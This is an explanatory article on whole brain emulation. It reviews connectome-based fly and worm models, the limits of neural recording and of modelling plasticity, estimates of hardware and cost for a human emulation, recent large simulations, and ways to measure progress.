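A few successful predictions were surprising, and these are better evidence than the overall percentage. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that they would instead suppress feeding on weak sugar solutions but not on strong ones, and experiments confirmed this. In a separate circuit for grooming the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same target neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group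 would strongly activate the target. Recordings confirmed this, although someone counting synapses would probably have expected both groups to do so.

The model's failures also help show what it is missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory neuron, which then stops suppressing a third. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea made flies behave as if the whole cell had been switched off, which suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

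Some assumptions matter much more than others. Making every synapse 30 percent weaker or stronger reduced accuracy only to 85 or 88 percent. But treating glutamate as excitatory stopped bitter tastes from suppressing feeding in the model and raised the false alarm rate in the optogenetic test from 1 to 16 percent. In flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons, depending on the receptor, and no method can yet determine which it does at each synapse in the brain.

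So the wiring, together with a guess at each neuron's sign, was enough to identify many of the neurons involved in two simple reflexes. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. They ran it for one second at a time, on circuits that lead fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement. Their analysis of its failures suggests that a similar model would do worse on circuits that depend on ongoing activity, internal states or memory.

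### When wiring is not enough

Theorists have studied the same problem in artificial networks, where they know every parameter. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) built a "teacher" network to stand for a real brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's activity. Both had the same wiring, but the student started with different neuron and synapse properties. The wiring often did not determine the activity, because networks with identical connections could perform the same task with different internal dynamics.

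Recording even a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove this ambiguity, according to the abstract of a talk on the work listed by the seminar site World Wide (2024). The theory can also suggest which neurons are most useful to record. A plausible reason so few are enough is that each neuron's activity depends on many others, so recording one also provides information about unrecorded cells. This is encouraging for emulation because researchers might not have to record every neuron. But the student had exactly the right wiring and the right form of equation. In a real project, the connectome would contain errors, and researchers would not know whether their equations were correct.

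Researchers can also use knowledge of what a circuit does to fill in missing parameters. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the measured wiring of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown parameters until it could detect motion. The trained network predicted the activity of individual neurons, although it had not been trained on recordings of that activity. According to Троицкий вариант, the predictions agreed with about 25 independent studies. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the approach is more likely to succeed when each neuron connects to only a few others, as is usual in brains.

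This method requires knowing what task the circuit performs, and Sandberg and Bostrom hoped emulation could do without that kind of understanding. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that such models show some promise, but that the challenge is to extend them to a whole brain, where researchers don't know what most circuits do. Motion detection is a well-understood function of a well-studied region, but nobody could write down a comparable training task for most of the human cortex.

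Recordings alone are also ambiguous. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) gives a simple example in which two recorded neurons appear to influence each other in much the same way in quite different circuits, because unrecorded neurons carry part of the signal. A cell's own recovery period after a spike can also look like inhibition from another cell. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) tests a cruder summary of activity, the number of independent patterns needed to describe a large group of neurons. Randomly connected networks reproduced the values found in real recordings, which were too short to distinguish one kind of wiring from another by this measure. So a model can match a general property of brain activity while having entirely the wrong connections.

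Wiring and recordings are therefore more useful together than separately. *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome* (2015) finds that the anatomy of networks in the cortex does not uniquely determine their activity, but that observed activity can narrow down uncertain parts of the anatomy.

Perturbation experiments add evidence about causes. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both. A researcher can tell the difference by switching on A alone and watching B. Randi and colleagues (2023) did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often travelled differently than predicted from the anatomy, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, as Zanichelli and colleagues report.

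Perturbations are also a harder test for a model than ordinary recordings. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes how neurons with very different internal parameters can behave identically in isolation but respond differently and unpredictably to the same disturbance. A model fitted only to normal activity might therefore fail when conditions change. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* finds that adding some biological features, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improves predictions of how a circuit responds when experimenters disturb it, both in simulated data and in mice. Other features did not help.

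### How much of a brain researchers can record

Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The main method for large populations is calcium imaging, in which neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell. The protein responds slowly, so separate spikes often blur together. Electrodes detect single spikes with millisecond precision, but usually from only hundreds to a few thousand neurons.

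| Animal | Largest share of neurons recorded at once | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | about 50 percent | fewer than two images a second; the body bends and neurons are hard to track |
| Larval zebrafish | about 80 percent | about one image a second; the head has to be fixed in place |
| Mouse | about 1 million neurons, a little over 1 percent | mostly the surface of the cortex |
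| Human | tiny samples | only patients who already need electrodes for medical reasons |

For the worm figure, researchers recorded roughly 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving animals, for 16 minutes per animal. Recording works better in zebrafish because their larvae are transparent. Newer proteins that respond directly to voltage can show individual spikes, and one team used them to image 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second. So far the team has presented data from only one fish.

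Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers can record about a hundred times as much information at any moment as they could in 2008. But in mammals, recording is likely to stay far behind scanning, because researchers can spend years scanning dead tissue but have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. They may therefore have a complete map of a mouse or human brain long before they can record more than a small part of its activity.

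This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want to apply rules learned in small animals to large ones. For example, if neurons with certain shapes and ion channels always respond in a certain way in fish, a model could assign the same response to similar cells elsewhere. To learn such rules, researchers need recordings, perturbations and a molecularly labelled connectome from the same individual. Hardly any datasets combine even two of these. The zebrafish project that recorded about 70,000 neurons before scanning the same brain should become one of the best, but its electron microscope images contain little molecular information.

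Rules learned from worms also may not hold in people, because many of the worm's neurons signal with graded changes in voltage instead of spikes. The larval zebrafish is closer to humans, since it is a vertebrate with spiking neurons, but it has no equivalent of most human thought.

### Fast responses and slow change

The processes in a functional model run on very different timescales, and researchers understand the fast ones much better than the slow ones.

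| Timescale | What happens | How well researchers can model it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | neurons combine their inputs and fire | well: researchers have tested the basic equations for decades |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use | fairly well: standard equations exist |
| Minutes to hours | synapses change strength for longer periods | partly: the equations fit laboratory experiments but may not fit natural activity |
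| Days to weeks | synapses form and disappear | poorly |

The main open question about the fast processes is how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A point neuron is simple, but it leaves out the long branches of real neurons, where signals can interact before they reach the cell body. A compartment neuron represents these interactions by dividing the cell into several connected electrical parts. Researchers can settle which is good enough by comparing both with recordings from small animals.

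Fast activity also seems fairly robust. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak, and the fly model gets many predictions right even though it uses identical parameters for every cell. A model of only the fast processes might therefore behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes.

However, it could not learn. In the fly model, only the voltages v_i and inputs g_i vary, while the weights w_ji stay fixed. The voltages and inputs fade within tens of milliseconds unless neurons keep one another active. A run leaves no trace in the model, so the thousandth taste of sugar has the same effect as the first, apart from random variation in the input. A human emulation with fixed synapses might be able to answer a question using memories already in the scanned brain, but it could not form a lasting memory of the question, acquire a skill or follow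 a line of research for a week. Most existing brain models, large and small, have this limitation.

Slow plasticity is harder to model partly because researchers can't observe enough of it. The methods that resolve every synapse destroy the tissue, so they can record each brain only once. To learn how a synapse changed, researchers need to know its state before and after, and everything that happened to it in between. They can follow cells in a dish more closely, but cultured cells lack the normal activity, hormones and sleep of a living brain.

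Longer-lasting changes in a synapse also involve more complicated machinery. A brief change may require only a few ions and vesicles, but a lasting one involves chains of chemical reactions, gene activation and the production of new proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even larval zebrafish need protein synthesis for long-term habituation to a repeated stimulus. In people, sleep, stress, hormones, drugs and genetic variants all affect learning. An equation that relates a synapse's strength only to the timing of spikes leaves out all of these influences.

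Errors in the slow rules would also accumulate. A small error in a simulated voltage may vanish as the voltage leaks back towards rest, but a small error in a lasting change to a synapse stays and affects everything learned afterwards. The emulation might then drift away from the original person's character, or into states that no biological brain could reach.

This is consistent with Benson-Tilsen's complaint that researchers know little about what neurons do over periods longer than about five seconds. That cutoff is probably too sharp, because there are useful models of synaptic change over minutes and hours. But nobody has shown that these models work throughout a brain under natural conditions, which a human emulation would require.

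### Three ways to find the rules of change

To work out the rules, researchers would need many examples of the form "a neuron of type X, in state Y, received inputs Z and changed in this way over time T". There are three main proposals for getting these examples.

One approach is to infer the rules from coarse measurements, such as brain scans of people while they learn. These are safe and already widely available. But each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules for single synapses could produce the same average. Even wiring diagrams and single-cell recordings leave room for several explanations, so this method looks the least promising as a main source of data, though it could help to check a finished model.

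A more direct method is to grow human neurons from stem cells in a dish, stimulate them in a controlled way, fix them after a set time and measure their molecules under a microscope. The neurons take one to three months to mature. Measuring a sample destroys it, so researchers would need separate samples for one minute, one hour and one day after the same stimulus. If a measurement takes half an hour, one microscope can make about 17,000 a year. A million measurements in a year would need about 60 microscopes, and 100 million would need about 6,000. Automation could handle this volume, but the larger programme would cost about as much as the brain scan itself.

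The weakness of this method is that a neuron in a dish may follow different rules from one in a brain. Researchers could add dopamine or a stress hormone to the dish, but they would have to know in advance which conditions matter. They could also check the results against living animals, but that would be slower.

The third proposal is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rules from chemistry. The inputs would be physical quantities such as how quickly molecules spread and how strongly they bind. Unlike an experiment, a simulation records every molecule at every moment, so one run might replace 10 to 100 physical measurements. Researchers could also easily vary one condition at a time.

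Simulating the molecules in a synapse currently takes an enormous amount of computing. In a 2025 simulation by Bartol and colleagues, ten seconds of activity by about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine (the small bump on a neuron that receives a synapse) took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours. The model covered one signalling pathway. Simulating 15 minutes to a few hours would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and including the other important pathways might multiply that by another 10 to 100. The total would be about 2 million to 240 million core-hours for each synapse and condition. Better algorithms could reduce this a great deal, since the simulation may not need to follow every molecule. But it would also need accurate values for all the reactions, many of which researchers have yet to measure.

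Laboratory experiments are therefore more practical at present, perhaps with simulations to fill gaps. The size of the programme needed is unknown because it depends on how the rules are organised. If there are 1,000 relevant types of neuron, testing each in 10 chemical states, with 10 patterns of input and at 10 points in time, would require a million measurements. If two further factors matter, such as the type of neighbouring cell and the neuron's recent history, and each has 10 levels, the total rises to 100 million.

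The real number could be smaller if many cell types share the same rules or if a few molecules predict most of the change. It could be much larger if the factors interact in complicated ways. Researchers would find out only by making some of the measurements and checking whether they predict the rest. The rules probably differ less between people than the wiring does, so scientists might have to do most of this work once, rather than for every brain they emulate.

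### The worm objection

Critics of emulation often point to *C. elegans*. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. They argue that if 40 years have not been enough to emulate 300 neurons, there is little hope of emulating the 86 billion in a human brain.

The usual reply is that the wiring was available but most of the other data were not. Researchers could not use light to activate chosen neurons in the worm until 2005, and large recordings of its neurons came later. The worm's body bends as it moves, which makes each cell hard to track. To measure a neuron's electrical properties directly, a scientist has to cut through the worm's tough skin and hold the animal still, and can study only one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, a collaborative project started in 2011, had recordings for only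 a small subset of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other species.

Even the wiring was less certain than the objection implies. The 1986 diagram combined parts of five animals, including a larva and a male. Up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, and researchers do not yet know which of these differences affect behaviour. The worm also depends heavily on neuropeptides, but none of the worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed include them.

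More recent work has filled some of these gaps. BAAIWorm (2024), the most detailed worm model so far, represents each of 136 neurons as many compartments and includes 14 kinds of ion channel. Its developers could compare only five of the neurons with direct electrical recordings. They assigned parameters to the others by grouping similar cells, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled the recordings. The model reproduces one kind of zigzag movement but does not learn.

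Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring, and could predict the worms' activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from the rate of improvement that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. A model that also used the wiring might need fewer, but nobody has yet shown how many.

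The reply explains the failure reasonably well but concedes an important part of the objection. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on worm emulation at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that past attempts to emulate the worm show a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. He proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. Collins (2019), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, was more optimistic about anatomy but also argued that models of whole networks would need information about synapse types and other molecular features.

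The comparison with flies also suggests that neuron count is a poor guide to how hard a nervous system is to model. A fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as a worm, yet Shiu and colleagues obtained useful predictions from a much simpler model. Fly neurons are probably easier to represent as units that add up their inputs and fire, whereas the worm relies more on graded voltages and signals outside synapses. The comparison is imperfect because the fly model had to predict which cells take part in a few reflexes, while critics ask for a simulated worm that behaves and learns like a real one.

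In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed an experiment that could settle much of the dispute. They want to activate the worm's neurons systematically and measure how every other neuron responds, until they know how each cell's output depends on its input. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments, far less than a mammal would need. If a team collected these data and still could not build a faithful emulation of the worm, missing recordings would no longer explain the failure, and the case for attempting a human brain would be much weaker.

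## The computer needed to run a human emulation

Even with a complete wiring diagram and a correct functional model, researchers would need a computer that could hold the model in memory and update it fast enough. In their 2008 roadmap, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the two things most likely to hold emulation back. The fastest supercomputers have since become about a thousand times faster. The main difficulty now is storing and moving the data rather than doing the arithmetic.

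### Estimates by level of detail

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from abstract modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for most levels by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per update and the updates per second. An operation here is one addition or multiplication.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory | Operations a second |
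|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population network | average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking network | each neuron's spikes and the state of each connection | 8 petabytes | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | voltages and currents in about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10 petabytes | 10^22 |
| 6. Metabolome | also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each compartment | 1 exabyte | 10^25 |
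| 9. Distribution of complexes | also the states and locations of proteins | 1 zettabyte | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | the position and speed of every molecule | 310 million exabytes | 10^43 |

In an informal poll, most people at the roadmap's workshop thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Level 6 requires ten million times as much processing power as level 4, so the poll narrows the range only a little. The figure for level 4 also looks ten times too low, because the factors Sandberg and Bostrom give for it (10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10^19.

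Zanichelli and colleagues still call the hardware requirements radically uncertain, again because nobody knows which biological details matter. They work out two reference cases. The simpler one uses the same kind of point neuron as the fly model, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The more detailed case gives each neuron five compartments with explicit ion channels, and each synapse a stock of transmitter that runs down with use and recovers within seconds. Neither case includes long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glial cells.

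Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations a second, or roughly 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI companies use. A mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs. These figures cover only running a finished model. Fitting the model's parameters to data could also take a lot of computing, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how much.

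### The detailed case

In the data released with the 2025 report, a five-compartment neuron takes 3.45 million operations a second. A synapse takes 80,000, or 8 operations at each of 10,000 time steps. For a whole brain running in real time:

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8.0 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19 operations a second

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19, and synapses account for 98 percent of it. This is probably why Schons's figure for the simplest neurons is almost as high, since even a very simple synapse needs a few operations at every step and each neuron has about 2,000 synapses. The total is far below the roadmap's level 5 because that level has thousands of compartments per neuron instead of five.

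El Capitan, a US supercomputer, performs about 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second, so the detailed case would need eight of them. Alternatively, it would need about 209,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, each of which performs 67 trillion operations a second in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The H100's advertised speeds are much higher, but they apply to multiplying dense grids of numbers, as machine learning does. A brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for an emulation to work that way.

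This weakens a comparison by Zanichelli and colleagues, who consider a human emulation within reach of clusters like xAI's Colossus, whose original 100,000 H100s could in theory exceed 10^20 operations a second. Without the special circuits for dense multiplication, that cluster would reach about 7 × 10^18 operations a second at standard precision, half of what the detailed case needs.

Moving the data is harder still. If each synapse's state takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads it 10,000 times a second, the processors must read 27 exabytes a second from memory. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second, so the computer would need about 9 million of them, or perhaps 900,000 if careful programming avoided nine-tenths of the reads. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory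 bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold.

### Computing only when a spike arrives

Most of this work is wasted, because in a typical 0.1-millisecond step almost no synapse receives a spike. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes the synapse's variables follow a known curve, so the program can calculate their current values in a single update of about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, the computation per synapse falls from 80,000 operations a second to 100.

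The reduction for the whole brain is smaller because the neurons still need updating at every step. The synapses would take 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second and the neurons 3.0 × 10^17 as before, for a total about 44 times lower than the original. Informal estimates that allow for the overhead of sending spikes between processors give a realistic reduction of 10 to 50 times. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a reduction of several orders of magnitude even in the detailed case, but their figure for the neurons limits it to about 47 times.

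In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected event-driven methods, which update a neuron only when a spike arrives, to bring almost no benefit for a brain. A neuron with 10,000 synapses whose inputs each fire once a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so updating it at every spike takes as much computation as updating it at every time step. Their calculation assumed that synapses need no computation between spikes. In the detailed case, however, each synapse has its own changing state, and event-driven methods save computation by not updating that state between spikes.

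Event-driven computing also reduces the memory traffic, from 27 exabytes a second to about 11 petabytes a second. But the computer still has to store the state of every synapse, including the silent ones. At 16 bytes each, 1.7 × 10^14 synapses need 2.7 petabytes. Long-term plasticity would roughly double this, because each synapse would also need a record of its recent activity. Storing some of the numbers less precisely would bring the total back down to about 3.5 petabytes. An emulation that could learn would therefore need about 3 to 5 petabytes, assuming researchers had found the rules of learning.

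An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 44,000 would hold 3.5 petabytes. About 5,000 would be enough for the arithmetic alone. Informal estimates usually range from 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. Anything below the top of that range depends on deleting the weakest half or more of the synapses to reduce the memory needed to 1 or 2 petabytes. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves correctly after those deletions.

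Even the full requirement is not far beyond existing machines. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do more arithmetic than the event-driven version needs, but nobody has tested whether its processors could exchange spikes quickly enough.

Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computing requirement. The roadmap estimates several hundred trillion operations a second for a convincing environment and about a hundred trillion for a body with realistic muscles. Together, these are less than a hundredth of the event-driven total.

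### Why an emulation could not run much faster than a person

Current hardware could not run a detailed emulation much faster than a human brain, although faster thinking is one of the hoped-for advantages of emulation. The processors must all finish each simulated 0.1-millisecond step and exchange the resulting spikes before any can start the next. At N times human speed, they have 100/N microseconds of real time for each step.

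With 20,000 processors, each would hold 4.3 million neurons. Updating those neurons takes about 1.5 billion operations per step, or 11 microseconds on an H100 using faster 16-bit arithmetic. At five times human speed, each step has to take 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for synapses and communication. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. More processors would reduce the time spent on arithmetic, but at 100 times human speed a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back.

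The informal estimate is therefore a maximum of about five times human speed, but this looks optimistic. The 20,000 processors could read about 60 petabytes a second from memory under ideal conditions. Spikes produce scattered reads, which typically achieve only 10 to 30 percent of that rate, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. Simulating every synapse in real time requires 11 petabytes a second, and running at five times that speed would require about 55. Deleting weak synapses would help, but an emulation on this hardware still might not run much faster than a person.

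The limit on communication may be less strict than the limit on arithmetic. Spikes take time to reach their targets (1.8 milliseconds in the fly model), so the processors might not need to exchange them at every step.

### What researchers have run

Two recent simulations come closest to what a human emulation would need, one in size and the other in detail.

In the larger simulation, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the slowest result. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to the links between GPUs, because the GPUs spent much of their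 time waiting for messages. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the Fudan platform, identifies memory size, memory access and communication as the bottlenecks.

The researchers estimated the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) rather than taking it from a connectome. They scanned the brain of one of the paper's authors and used the amount of grey matter in each voxel to set its number of neurons. A second kind of MRI, which tracks how water moves along bundles of fibres, gave the probability that any two voxels were connected, but it cannot show in which direction signals travel. The program then assigned individual connections at random, within the limits set by these neuron counts and probabilities.

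Lu and colleagues then compared the model with recordings of blood flow in the same man's brain. At rest, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had continually adjusted the strength of the model's synapses to make it follow those signals. A better test used recordings made while the man looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The researchers fitted the model's activity only in the area that receives visual input and let it spread from there. The average correlation over the whole brain was 0.53, and the model's activity predicted his 30 ratings with a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of their variation.

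The Fudan run shows that a computer can keep track of as many neurons as a human brain has, but not that the model thinks or remembers anything. The model has no learning or signal delays, and it includes between a twentieth and a half of the synapses in a real brain. It advances in one-millisecond steps, which produced voltage errors of about 5 percent within one simulated second.

Neuron count alone is a poor measure of progress. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on just 27 processors, but one second of brain time took 50 days. He avoided storing the connections in memory by having the program regenerate each one when it was needed, which is possible only if the connections follow a formula.

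The more detailed simulation, from 2025, is a model of the mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. It has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* and SciTechDaily. It models the neurons' branches and the electrical signals across their membranes. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents a typical mouse and could not contain any one animal's memories.

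Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who also co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, called the run a technical milestone that makes much larger models achievable. His colleague Tadashi Yamazaki called it "only the first step". A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses as the simulation. In 2006 researchers had already simulated more neurons on an IBM supercomputer, running 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses at about 1/6,000 of real-time speed. The 2025 run was new in having more realistic cells and using measured data.

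### The running cost

Renting an H100 processor costs about $2 an hour. An emulation that needed 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million to run continuously for a year. If it needed 10,000 to 40,000, the hourly cost would be $20,000 to $80,000. These figures exclude the cost of scanning the brain and building the model.

If a senior professional costs $200 an hour, the emulation would cost 200 times as much as hiring the person it was copied from. Even at five times human speed, an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate. The roadmap found that memory per dollar had been improving tenfold every 4.8 years. If that trend resumed, a real-time emulation would cost the same as the professional in about 11 years.

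Current AI systems are far cheaper than either. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to price their models' output. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo costs less than ten cents. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. Many AI models also produce a long chain of hidden reasoning before they answer, but even if this multiplied the cost by 100, the memo would still cost less than $10.

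The same hardware could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needs 8 to 16 GPUs, though future models may need more. Such an emulation could not compete with people or AI for ordinary intellectual work, but a faithful copy of a particular expert might be worth a high price for some work.

The supply of AI chips would also limit how many emulations could run. Informal projections put the world's stock at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One percent of that stock would run about 20 emulations.

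### Cheaper and more expensive versions

Since memory sets the size of the computer, the cost depends mostly on how much state the emulation has to store.

| What the emulation has to store | Memory | H100s needed to hold it | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons (level 3) | 50 terabytes | about 600 | about $1,250 |
| The detailed case with plasticity, without the weakest synapses | 1–2 petabytes | 12,500–25,000 | $25,000–$50,000 |
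| The detailed case with plasticity and every synapse | 3.5–5 petabytes | 44,000–62,500 | $88,000–$125,000 |
| Small molecules in every compartment (level 6) | 1 exabyte | 12.5 million | $25 million |

Simplifying the neurons alone would barely change the cost, because the synapses take up nearly all the memory. But it could make the emulation faster. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs roughly a hundredth or less of the arithmetic of a five-compartment one, so updating the neurons would no longer take up most of each time step. The computer could be much smaller only if a model could merge or discard synapses and still work.

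Distillation, which in machine learning means training a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a large one, could save much more. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities centres on 10^15 operations a second, which about 15 H100s could supply for $30 an hour. A distilled emulation that efficient would cost less per hour than a human professional.

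Carlsmith's figure does not show that distillation can reduce an emulation's computation to that level. If each brain region's spikes can serve as training data, a smaller network might learn to imitate the next few seconds of activity with fairly little compute. If the trainers can use only what the emulation says and does, they have far less information. Teaching the network how a person's beliefs and memories develop over a year might require running the full emulation for a simulated year, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and raise ethical questions if the emulation can have experiences. The smaller network might also be only a simulation of the person, not an emulation.

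Neuromorphic chips would address the memory wall by storing the state of synapses next to the circuits that update them, and they compute mainly when spikes arrive. Hala Point, a neuromorphic system that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 such systems by neuron count, but about 1,300 by synapse count. Its neurons are also much simpler than those in the detailed case, whose voltages change continuously and so are hard to simulate on chips that compute mainly when spikes arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that cheap special-purpose hardware might improve performance by several orders of magnitude. Lu and colleagues are more cautious, and say that existing neuromorphic systems lack both the capacity for a human-scale model and a good way to handle the brain's irregular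 long-range connections.

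## How progress can be measured

Researchers can easily measure how many neurons they have recorded, how much tissue they have imaged and how many cells they have simulated. These numbers measure the inputs to an emulation, but not whether a finished model works like the brain it copies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard way to test that.

### Measures of the inputs

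Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron, one input to brain emulation, fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, in 2025 prices. The estimate covers every step from preparing the tissue to correcting the traced neurons.

However, the figure compares neurons of very different sizes. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres of brain, and a human brain has about 17 times as much tissue per neuron. With the same methods, a human neuron would probably cost much more than $100.

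Zanichelli and colleagues score recordings by multiplying the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of measurements per second, with the rate capped at 200. Recording 1,000 neurons 200 times a second therefore scores the same as recording 200,000 neurons once a second, although only the faster recording could show separate spikes. The measure also doesn't account for how long a recording lasts. In every species they reviewed, the longest recordings cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's lifespan.

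All these numbers could keep improving without making the models more accurate, since a cheaper connectome would still not show neuropeptides.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website accompanying the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, represent different cell types, use neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. The list doesn't include plasticity or neuromodulators, so a model could qualify without being able to learn.

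The two versions of the report define "whole brain" differently. The full text sets the threshold at 90 percent of the neurons, while the website sets it at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. The fly model of Shiu and colleagues simulates about 91 percent of the neurons in the fly's brain, so it counts as a whole-brain model only under the full text's definition. Shiu is a co-author of the report and, as the website discloses, owns shares in a brain emulation company, so he has an interest in where the field sets its thresholds.

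The best-known models each fall short of the minimum in a different way.

| Model | Share of the brain's neurons | Source of the wiring | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm (2024) | 45 percent | measured, with adjusted synapses | many compartments |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly model (2024) | 91 percent | measured | point neurons with identical properties |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | 14 percent | estimated from databases | branched |
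| Fudan University's human-scale model (2024) | about 100 percent | estimated from MRI, with random individual connections | point neurons |

The fly model comes closest. Apart from the disputed 95 percent threshold, its main shortcoming is that its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit other cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, although their published scales list eleven. Some dimensions cover what the model does, such as how complex its behaviour is, how well it handles new situations and how long a period it learns over. Others cover what is inside it, such as the accuracy of its wiring, cell types and neuromodulators. The plasticity scale, for example, runs from a network that never changes to one whose connections grow and disappear. No model scored highly on every dimension, and some of the properties do not appear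 in any model. The scores are more useful separately than added together, because very detailed neurons can't make up for random wiring.

### Predicting activity the model has not seen

A model with many adjustable parameters can match the data it was fitted to and still predict other data poorly, so researchers usually fit a model to part of a recording and test its predictions against the rest. The Fudan model, for example, matched one man's brain activity much better on the data it was fitted to than on a harder test.

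*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of this kind for larval zebrafish, the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record activity across the whole brain at the level of single cells. It uses a recording of one fish's brain activity made while the fish viewed a range of visual stimuli. Models receive a stretch of past activity and forecast what each neuron does next. Some work from a separate activity trace for each neuron, while others work directly from the three-dimensional video, as in *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025). Because every model forecasts the same recording, researchers can compare their scores.

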